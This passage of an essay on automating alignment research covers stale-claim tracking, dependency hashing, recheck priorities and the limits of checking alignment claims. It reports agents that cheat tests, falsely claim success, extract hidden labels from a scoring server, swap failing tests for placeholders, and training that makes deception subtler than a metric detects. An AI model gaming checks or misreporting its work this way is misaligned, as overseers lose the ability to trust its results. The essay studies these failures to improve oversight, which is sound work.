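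| Claim | M agrees with the human labels in 88% of conversations |
| Evidence | The results file, and the row that contains the 88% |
| Checks | Who checked the claim, how, and the hashes of all inputs at the time |
| Status | Valid, stale, or replaced by a named version |

The definition of "misleading" needs its own entry because a program can change it without changing any data. Every score from M would then need to be checked again.

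The judge model depends on the models and data used to make it. If researchers fine-tuned it by training an existing model further, it depends on both the original model and the new training data. If they merged several models by combining their parameters, it depends on all of them. They may also have distilled it, which means training it to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The judge and its teacher may share no parameters, so comparing their files won't reveal the connection. If the teacher had seen the 500 labelled conversations during training, the judge might agree with the labels much more often on those conversations than on new ones, and only a record of the judge's training would explain why.

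Models that a company hosts are harder to track, because the program has no file to hash and the company can change the model without renaming it. The program can record the model's name and the date, and ask it a fixed set of questions from time to time to see whether its answers have changed.

### An exact rule for software

For software, *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) gives an exact rule for when a check goes stale. It describes a tool that tracks agents' claims about code, such as "the tests pass". The tool divides the code into modules and identifies which modules import which. A module's "dependency cone" is the module itself plus everything it relies on, directly or through other modules.

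The tool computes a cone hash for each module from the module's own files and the cone hashes of the modules it imports. (Modules that import one another share one cone hash.) When an agent makes a claim about a module, the tool stores the module's current cone hash with the claim. The claim is stale if the module's cone hash later differs from the stored one.

This invented research project has five modules, each with one claim:

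| Module | Imports | After an edit to `text` | After an edit to `plots` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `text` | Nothing | Stale | Valid |
| `metric` | `text` | Stale | Valid |
| `experiment` | `metric` | Stale | Valid |
| `plots` | Nothing | Valid | Stale |
| `report` | `experiment` and `plots` | Stale | Stale |

Editing `text` changes its hash. The cone hash of `metric` includes that hash, so it changes too, and so do the cone hashes of `experiment` and `report`. The claim about `plots` is still valid.

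Tiwari and colleagues prove that a claim goes stale exactly when something in its cone changes, as long as no two different files have the same hash. Simpler rules would mark some claims incorrectly. If the tool hashed only the module itself, the claims about `metric`, `experiment` and `report` would still be marked as valid after an edit to `text`. If it hashed the whole project, the same edit would make the claim about `plots` stale even though nothing in that claim's cone had changed.

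### How the shape of the graph affects the cost

Tiwari and colleagues measured the difference on five public code repositories, with one claim per module. For each repository they drew 100 random sets of four modules to edit:

| Repository | Modules | Claims to recheck, using cone hashes | Claims rechecked if the tool hashes only the module | Needed rechecks missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
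| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 28% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 68% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 46% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29% |

The last column seems to understate the problem, because it apparently weights every set of edits equally, however many claims the edits affect. Over all the FastAPI trials, 7.9% of claims needed a recheck and hashing only the module caught 2.1% of claims, so it missed about 73% of the rechecks needed.

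FastAPI's graph is wide and shallow. Hundreds of small example modules rely on one main package, and few modules rely on the examples. Four random edits usually land on examples, so they make few claims stale. Axum has many more modules that a lot of others rely on. Under the tool's rules, editing any of 24 of its 90 modules requires the strictest level of review, mostly because so much relies on them. Four random edits have about a 72% chance of including at least one of those 24.

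The 7.9% figure is probably too low for FastAPI's actual history because real edits aren't random. FastAPI's main package was its most frequently edited module, with 38 changes in 90 days, and an edit to it affects 177 of the 195 modules.

A research program may well resemble FastAPI, with many experiments relying on a few shared metrics and datasets. Most edits would then require little rechecking, but an edit to a metric like M would require a lot. This is another reason to check M early, before agents have built much on it. It is also a reason to group edits to M, since three fixes released together need one round of rechecks instead of three.

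### Stopping when the output is the same

The cone hash changes even when an edit doesn't affect what the code computes. For example, if an agent adds a comment to `text`, four claims go stale.

Some build systems, the programs that turn source code into finished software, handle this better by using a method called early cutoff, which Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2018) describe in *Build Systems à la Carte*. Suppose a programmer adds a comment to a source file, main.c, and the build system compiles it again into an intermediate file, main.o. If main.o is identical to the previous version, the build system stops, because nothing that relies on main.o can have changed. Google's Bazel does this, but the older and widely used Make does not.

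Early cutoff works only if the system stores a hash of each step's direct inputs, such as main.o. If it stores only the hashes of the original source files, every edit appears to affect every step downstream of it. The cone hash has this limitation because it is computed only from source files.

A research program can use early cutoff whenever a step gives identical output each time. Suppose an agent tidies the code that builds dataset D. If rerunning the code produces an identical D, the checks on its six downstream results are still valid, so one rerun replaces six rechecks. Claims about the code itself, such as that it would also handle longer conversations, still need another check.

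Even when an input changes, many of the conclusions that rely on it may still be right. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated business assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored its conclusions for later use. Each conclusion followed a fixed rule, such as "yes if at least two of these four facts are true". If three of the four were recorded as true and one of those turns out to be false, the answer is still yes. After corrections, only about a quarter of the downstream conclusions needed to change.

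Chae and colleagues then had a language model record only the inputs that materially supported each conclusion. At the greatest depth they tested, following these records reached only about half of the downstream conclusions, but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following random records with the same number of links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones. In a live test, the selective records reduced the number of conclusions the system had to work out again by 44% to 57%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

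The saving depends on conclusions having more support than they need. In a separate test where each answer was a chain of lookups, every link mattered, so almost nothing could be left out. A research program also needs to keep the full list of inputs to each conclusion, because an agent that redoes the conclusion has to consult all of them again.

### Results that vary between runs

Early cutoff is harder to use for experiments, because repeating one often gives a slightly different result. If an agent retrains a model with a new seed, the new file will almost certainly have a different hash. A program that compared only hashes would recheck everything downstream after every retraining.

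The program therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference it treats as no change. Suppose a measured gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and the tolerance is two points. Two runs of an unchanged experiment will differ by more than two points about 16% of the time, causing needless rechecks. If an edit lowers the true gain by two points, the program will miss it half the time. Averaging five runs before the edit and five after it, with a tolerance of one point, reduces these rates to about 11% and 6%, but takes five times as much computing.

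Small changes can also add up. Suppose five edits to M each lower the measured gain from a training method by 1.5 points. Each change is within a tolerance of two points, but together they reduce the gain from 12 points to 4.5. The program can prevent this by comparing each new value with the one at the last full check, instead of with the previous version. The second edit would then trigger a recheck, because the total change would be three points. Small changes in several inputs can add up in the same way, so the program has to compare the final result as well as each input.

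A program can also state the tolerance as part of the claim. *Geist in the Machine* (Magee, 2026) describes a paper on AI tutors that Claude wrote under Magee's direction, with a ledger of 119 claims that a computer can test. Each entry locates a claim in the text, extracts the relevant number from the data and tests whether it meets a stated condition. One claim, for example, passes if an effect is at least 0.3 standard deviations, so a small change in the effect causes a failure only if it takes the effect below that threshold. The test recalculates the number from stored data, so it can't show whether a new experiment would give the same answer.

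Variation between runs can also produce results that don't belong together. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of a tool that measures how fast a program runs, with different measurements each time, and a second tool that turns them into a report. If the build system deletes the old measurements, makes new ones and then reuses the stored report because the program hasn't changed, the report no longer matches the measurements. Engineers call this a Frankenbuild. A research program could make the same mistake by retraining a model on the same data and attaching the old model's safety results to the new one. It should therefore tie each check to the exact model file, not only to the method and data that produced it.

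### Blocking and repairing downstream claims

Once a program knows which claims are stale, it has to stop agents from relying on them. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, traces this idea to Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when those reasons no longer held.

If an upstream claim fails its test in Magee's ledger, the software marks the claims that depend on it as "blocked" and doesn't test them. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that can also record alternative support. One claim might need both an experiment and a robustness check, while another might need just one of two experiments. When someone corrects an experiment, the software marks the claims that no longer have enough support as stale and blocks any statement in a manuscript that relies on them.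 It makes these updates together, and if any of them fails a consistency check, it makes none.

Kumar and colleagues tried this on 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects. Each time, the claim lost its support, the software flagged the matching statement, and both recovered once new evidence was in place. But the developers themselves had entered the links between evidence and claims, so the trial shows only that the ledger works when its links are right.

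Other systems redo the affected work. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that look for the earliest faulty item in a graph of hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims. The system deletes everything that depends on that item, repairs the item, and regenerates the deleted work in order. If the repair leaves more faults than before, or breaks a previously sound chain of evidence, the system goes back to an earlier version. Its claim support rate was about 38%, compared with 27% for the best competing system, so most claims apparently still lacked support.

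Deleting everything downstream of a changed result can waste work. Kumar and colleagues simulated a simplified version of this approach and found that it withdrew 30% of the claims that had another sufficient line of support.

Redoing work also helps only if the agent gets it right. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that store conclusions, such as a list of someone's important contacts. After the person redefined terms like "important", an assistant that never noticed the change got about 7.5% of the affected items right. An assistant that noticed nearly every change and had its model redo the answers got about 6.7% right. Exact recalculation was right at least 91% of the time, and programs written by the models closed most of the gap between the model's redone answers and exact recalculation. Stronger models also did much better. A research program should therefore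 save the code behind each result and rerun it, instead of asking an agent to work out the result again.

An agent that has to renew a stale check may weaken it instead. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' test scenarios, a scripted agent breaks the code, replaces the test that would have failed with a placeholder, and gets a careless reviewer to approve the result. Their tool still blocks the change because fewer tests ran than before. It blocked all nine dishonest scenarios, although the same people designed both the scenarios and the defences.

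Withdrawn claims should stay on record, clearly labeled. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a ledger that stores each outdated number next to its replacement, so that nobody copies the old one from an early draft. One number changed from +0.82 to −0.28 after a fairer comparison. *PACMI* adds that an outdated record still correctly answers questions about the past, such as which claims the program had accepted when it made a decision.

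### Which rechecks to do first

After an edit to M, the program should first decide whether M needs another full check. Deming's rule still applies, with p now the chance that the edit broke M. A full check takes 20 hours and an error would lose 500, so the check is worthwhile if p is above 4%. If p is lower, a quick test of the edited part is a better use of time.

The program can then look for a quick way to find which downstream results have changed. If it saved the models' answers from each experiment, it can score them again with the new M without repeating the experiments. Suppose rescoring takes 15 minutes per result, or six hours for all 24, and 19 stay within their tolerance. The other five need a full recheck of four hours each, which brings the total to 26 hours, compared with 96 hours for fully rechecking all 24.

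If there isn't time for all five, the program can rank them with the earlier priority score. In this example, three of them report gains of different sizes, and the overall safety assessment uses finding C, so the program counts it as ten results:

| Finding | Reported gain | Chance that the edit overturned it | Results affected | Time to recheck | Score per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 2% | 1 | 4 hours | 0.005 |
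| B | 2 points | 50% | 6 | 4 hours | 0.75 |
| C | 6 points | 10% | 10 | 4 hours | 0.25 |

With eight hours, the program should recheck B and C. Any result that relies on M only through B should wait until B has been rechecked. The program can then withdraw that result if B turns out to be wrong, or skip rechecking it if B hasn't changed. The program should mark A as stale and keep it out of important decisions until someone has time to check it.

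A program that can't estimate these chances could use the risk score that Tiwari and colleagues give each module:

risk = ½ × min(1, edits in the last 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, modules that import it / 10)

A module that agents edited four times and 24 others import would score 0.6 (0.1 + 0.5). FastAPI's main package has the maximum score of 1. How much checking an edit needs depends on the highest risk among the affected modules and the number affected. The lowest level requires the edited modules to pass their tests. Higher levels require tests on every affected module, then an adversarial review, and finally a person's approval.

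The score is easy to calculate, but it treats a module with 10 direct users the same as one with 171, and it does not account for how long a check takes. It is therefore more useful for deciding how strict to be about an edit than for ranking a program's most reused results.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

All of these methods can fail if the records are incomplete. Kumar and colleagues deleted links at random from simulated research records and then withdrew some of the evidence. With 5% of the links missing, the ledger let through 17.2% of the statements it should have blocked, and with 10% missing, it let through 24.2%. Failures rise this quickly because a claim that needs several pieces of evidence can lose its protection when any one link is missing. False links also did harm, because they could look like alternative support for a claim that had lost its real support. The ledger's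 own records can't be used to detect a missing link.

Software can find some links without agents declaring them. Tiwari and colleagues' tool reads import statements, but it can miss modules that a program loads while running. Bazel can run a step in a sandbox, a closed environment designed to contain only the declared inputs, so that a missing declaration makes the step fail visibly. Mokhov and colleagues doubt that any sandbox captures every dependency, including the processor model.

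A program could also test its records by altering an input. For example, an agent could shuffle the labels in a copy of dataset D and rerun some quick experiments. If a result changes by more than its usual variation but isn't listed as downstream of D, the records are missing a link.

Tracking file changes doesn't reveal which assumptions findings share. Twenty findings might all assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. If someone shows that they don't, no file changes, so every hash still matches. If the agents labeled each finding with its assumptions, the labels would show which findings to recheck.

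Later work can also depend on a result through an idea, without any file recording the link. For example, an agent might read that a certain kind of training makes models more honest and design a similar method. If the original finding turns out to be wrong, the new method's own test results still count as evidence, but the program should consider them more likely to be wrong because there was less reason to expect the method to work.

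*TRACE* (2026) describes one way to look for undeclared connections. When new information arrives, the system first proposes a broad set of earlier statements that the information might undermine. A separate step then checks each statement against the original observations, because new information can share a topic with a statement without undermining it. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one. A research program with thousands of results might limit the search to those that share a metric, a dataset or a labelled assumption with the new finding, because comparing every new finding with every old one could take a great deal of computing.

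If agents dropped a good method because M was faulty, that method has no downstream result to recheck. Kumar and colleagues' ledger stores decisions as well as claims, and Yin and colleagues want logs to include rejected candidates. A program that recorded "dropped because of its score on M" could reopen the decision when someone repairs M.

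## Which claims about alignment can be checked at all

All seven policies assume that some check could expose a faulty result. If no available check would flag a claim when it is wrong, the catch rate c in the priority score, pcL / C, is zero, and so is the score, however likely or harmful an error would be. Checking such a claim wastes time, and it does harm if the program then records the claim as verified.

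### Six kinds of claim

The catch rate for a claim about alignment depends heavily on what kind of claim it is. The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of claim | Example | Best available check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or code | A monitoring program never crashes on logs under 64 MB | A proof checker | Whether the program looks for the right things |
| Behaviour on a fixed test | A model misled users in 4% of 1,000 test conversations | Rerunning the test and relabelling a sample | How the model behaves elsewhere |
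| Effect of a training method | A method halves that 4% | Retraining with new seeds and scoring on benchmarks that nobody used to develop the method | Whether the model is more honest or only better at such tests |
| Meaning of an internal representation | A pattern in a model's internal activity represents an intention to deceive | Suppressing the pattern to see whether deception stops | Whether the pattern represents something that merely accompanies deception |
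| Carry-over to stronger models | The method will also work on the company's next model | Trying it on a series of larger existing models | Whether the next model differs in some important way |
| Overall safety assessment | The next model is 99% likely to be safe to deploy | Examining each piece of evidence | Whether the pieces justify 99% |

Claims about internal representations can only be partly checked. Suppose a pattern appears in 95% of a model's known lies and 5% of its honest answers. It might represent deception, or it might only represent saying something that most people would disbelieve. Researchers can test the second explanation with true statements that sound false. If the pattern appears in those statements too, they have refuted the claim that it represents deception. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one rival explanation, but there may be others that nobody has thought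 of.

A claim about a stronger model is easier to check once that model exists, because researchers can test it directly. But the program may need the answer earlier, to decide whether to train the model.

### Why errors may go undetected

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess the safety of the next. In the paper's version, the overall safety assessment estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that the plan could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if none of the agents sabotages the research.

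Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when people's judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research depends on several of these hard-to-supervise tasks, including deciding what an experiment on a weaker or closely supervised model implies about a stronger model in real use, and combining many uncertain findings into a single probability.

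Training can make the errors on such tasks harder to find. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The agent now makes half as many errors, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 18%, and undetected errors have fallen only from 50 to 41. A program that still relied on the catch rate it measured before training would be far too confident in its reviews.

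Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a filename the model being tested can read. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

Other sciences have recovered from long periods of mistaken belief. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That mistake harmed nobody, but if an overall safety assessment is wrong, the first clear sign may be a dangerous act by a model that its developer has already released.

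Bowkis and colleagues support parts of this argument with measurements of current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that agents produce misleading work under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that such work goes unnoticed, since the developers caught it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their prediction is about harder tasks and more capable agents, for which nobody can yet measure the rate of undetected errors.

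### Ten papers that share one assumption

The program can combine findings wrongly even if each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model can play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers fail as evidence.

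As an invented example, suppose we put the chance that the model is scheming at 20% before reading the ten papers, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the results are independent, together they are 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely if the model isn't scheming, and the chance that it is falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same ten results as a safe one. The results are then only about ten times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, because a scheming model has at least a 10% chance of producing them.

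| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share the theory | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers that share the theory | 2.4% |
| Ten papers that share the theory and one that doesn't use it | 1.2% |

Treating the papers as independent makes the risk look about 100 times smaller than it is. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would barely change the estimated risk, but one paper that didn't use the theory would halve it. An automated program can easily produce the 90 papers, and a reader could mistake their number for strong evidence.

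None of the ten papers contains a mistake, so all of them could pass reruns, new seeds and a careful reading. A label for the theory would reveal the problem if someone had written one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some shared dependencies are unknown, and that comparing papers in pairs won't reveal all of them. Some come from the agents, which may share weights and training data, and others from human reviewers who share biases.

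### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

Two experiments by researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program give the best evidence for optimism. In one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

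They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered". The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat responses and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

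The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

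Some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions meant to differ from the training data, so a held-out test catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they tested the best method from the chat data this way, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second method they tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

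They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method and suspect that they applied it badly, so this doesn't show that the agents' methods fail on large models in general. The result is still a reason to check separately whether a method carries over to a new setting.

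### Ten measurable failures

The second experiment came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and answering disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and could train a model for about 30 minutes per method.

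For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 27% but score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting one weak benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

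The researchers added several other safeguards. Before training, each agent had to write a description of its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. A monitoring model compared the description with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data. The researchers also set aside another benchmark that the agents never saw. Finally, in audits run with a tool called Petri, another model invented new scenarios and talked with the trained model to try to provoke the bad behaviour.

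For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in almost all of the audits, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. That comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150, so luck probably raised it.

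A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these involved retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none became a reported result. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

Another safeguard caught few problems. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but each test had only a few hundred questions, so they could miss a drop of about ten points. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, and all passed this check.

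Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This resembles the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which one generation of models aligns the next. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that type of audit, so the 65% isn't an independent measure of how well the training worked.

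### Why those tasks were checkable

Both experiments used problems whose results could already be scored numerically. Anthropic calls its April problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single, objective measure of success. The ten failures in the August experiment already had public benchmarks, appeared in small models and took half an hour of training to test. A wrong answer was harmless because nobody was going to release the models. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that researchers can measure in this way.

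Within those limits, agents can be very good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended machine learning problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with an estimated 2.3 times less compute, though the 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

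Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that if agents can safely do empirical research, their results can make it safer to hand over conceptual research, where no experiment can settle the answer. For instance, experiments could show which oversight methods catch planted errors in arguments, or how far good behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. Anthropic makes a similar case for its April problem, arguing that a method that lets weak teachers train strong students could help people train agents to judge fuzzier work.

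Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm that good performance has carried over to a task without a way to evaluate performance on that task. Suppose agents learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and researchers hope this also makes the agents good at designing new tests. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agents will have learned to predict the wrong thing, and researchers won't be able to tell that from the agents' high scores.

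The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can find tasks that closely resemble the hard ones and have known answers. Carlsmith's case is strong if they can do this for the tasks that matter most, and weak otherwise.

### How well models judge safety research

Choosing which research to pursue is one of the hard tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each proposal so that one person's preferences could be compared with those of others.

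At first, the researchers' preferences matched in 53% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion in pairs helped, and the judgements researchers then made with strong confidence matched those of people outside the pair 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

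The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the test is a poor guide to which model is better. But the results show no sign of the rapid progress that models have made on tasks with a clear score.

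A commenter on the online summary of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores, but the test would still measure agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would lead to useful research, so a model that always agreed with the experts would also repeat their mistakes.

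There is also evidence that a good score on one test of alignment can mislead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and measured their misbehaviour on a set of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model on the quite different task of advising people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A research program that used only the test would have approved both methods.

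Chen and colleagues found something similar when they required agents to propose more novel methods. For sycophancy, the novel method did at least as well as the usual one on the benchmarks, but it did worse in the audits.

### Which policies work for which claims

For proofs, code and behaviour on fixed tests, the main constraint on checking is time, so a research program can run all the quick checks and prioritize the longer ones by how often later work is likely to reuse the result.

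Checking the effect of a training method takes more care, because the usual check is another benchmark. Random audits work well if the auditors use benchmarks that the agents have never seen and replace those benchmarks regularly. Later experiments that use the method are also informative, unless they measure success with the same metric.

A label on a claim about internal representations can list the rival explanations that researchers have ruled out. A depth cap is also useful because these claims are easy to chain together. For example, an agent might use one interpreted pattern to identify a second, then use the second to explain a model's behaviour.

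The program should record a claim that a method will work on stronger models as a conditional result, and label it with the range of models tested, such as "works on models with 2 to 14 billion parameters". The next agent can learn much more from that label than from "works". Each time a stronger model becomes available, the program should treat the claim as unchecked, even though no file has changed.

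These policies help least with the overall safety assessment. Random audits estimate the error rate across many similar results, but a program makes few overall assessments and may never learn which were wrong. No certificate can establish the final probability. Waiting for later use to expose a mistake means releasing the model. Labels are the most useful of the seven policies here, because they at least let reviewers work out how much of the evidence depends on each assumption.

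### When the metric itself is wrong

A flawed metric can get past all seven policies. Suppose a model misleads users in 100 of 1,000 test conversations, obviously in 60 and subtly in 40. Human labellers notice only the 60 obvious cases. Metric M flags the same 60, so it agrees with the human labels in every conversation. An agent then develops a training method that makes the 60 obvious deceptions subtle. M's score falls from 6% to zero, but the model still misleads users in 10% of conversations.

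Checking everything doesn't help, because M passes its check against the human labels. Checking the most reused results first only makes M pass sooner. Agents can write "if M is valid" on every later result, but the program will remove that condition once M has passed. Passing also resets the unverified depth to zero. Random auditors who rely on M or on the human labels will find no errors, and a certificate can prove only that the code computes M correctly. Later experiments will appear to succeed, since each one lowers M's score.

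Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow when agents invent the metrics as well as optimize them. People designed the metrics in both of Anthropic's experiments. An agent's metric is more likely to contain a flaw that people don't notice, and every later method that agents optimize against it will inherit the flaw.

The program can still catch the error if it has a source of evidence that doesn't share M's blind spot. When researchers test M on models trained to mislead, they could include subtle deception or give the labellers facts that the user in the conversation didn't have. Audits with newly invented scenarios can also help. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, one Claude model invented the scenarios and judged the answers while another developed the methods, so the two may share blind spots.

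### Making more claims checkable

One way to study hard tasks is to use versions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from partway through a finished research project, one too recent to be in its training data, and asking it to continue. Researchers can then compare its conclusions with what the project found. They also suggest giving people tasks that only experts can judge, to see which forms of AI assistance bring their judgements closer to the experts'. Either approach could measure a catch rate, but only for problems that someone has already solved.

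Oversight methods such as debate try to divide a hard question into parts that people can judge. In an overall safety assessment, some of those parts are still fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to recombine them. Engineers sometimes write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. In the ten-paper example, such a network would show that all ten papers rely on the shared theory, but only if someone knew to include the theory in the diagram.

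Another proposal, from Bowkis and colleagues, is "compactification", in which an agent periodically writes a few new research outputs that capture what the whole collection of papers has shown. A second agent reads only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. If the first agent instead chose the most important existing papers, reviewers would have to trust its choice.

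If ten new outputs could stand in for 1,000 results, people could check the ten thoroughly. At the 120 GPU-hours per independent replication assumed earlier, replicating ten would take 1,200 GPU-hours instead of 120,000. Reviewers could also look for shared assumptions among ten papers much more easily than among 1,000.

Nobody appears to have tested this yet. One weakness is that the score measures how well the new outputs predict the old conclusions, whether or not those conclusions are true. If all 1,000 results depend on the same faulty metric, the best condensed version will reproduce its errors. The second agent might also guess many of the conclusions without reading the new outputs if it has the same training as the agents that reached them. The program could reduce this problem by subtracting the score the second agent gets without reading anything. To catch errors from a shared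 metric, the program would have to require that the new outputs include new experiments that measure the same property in a different way, and investigate any conclusion that changes.
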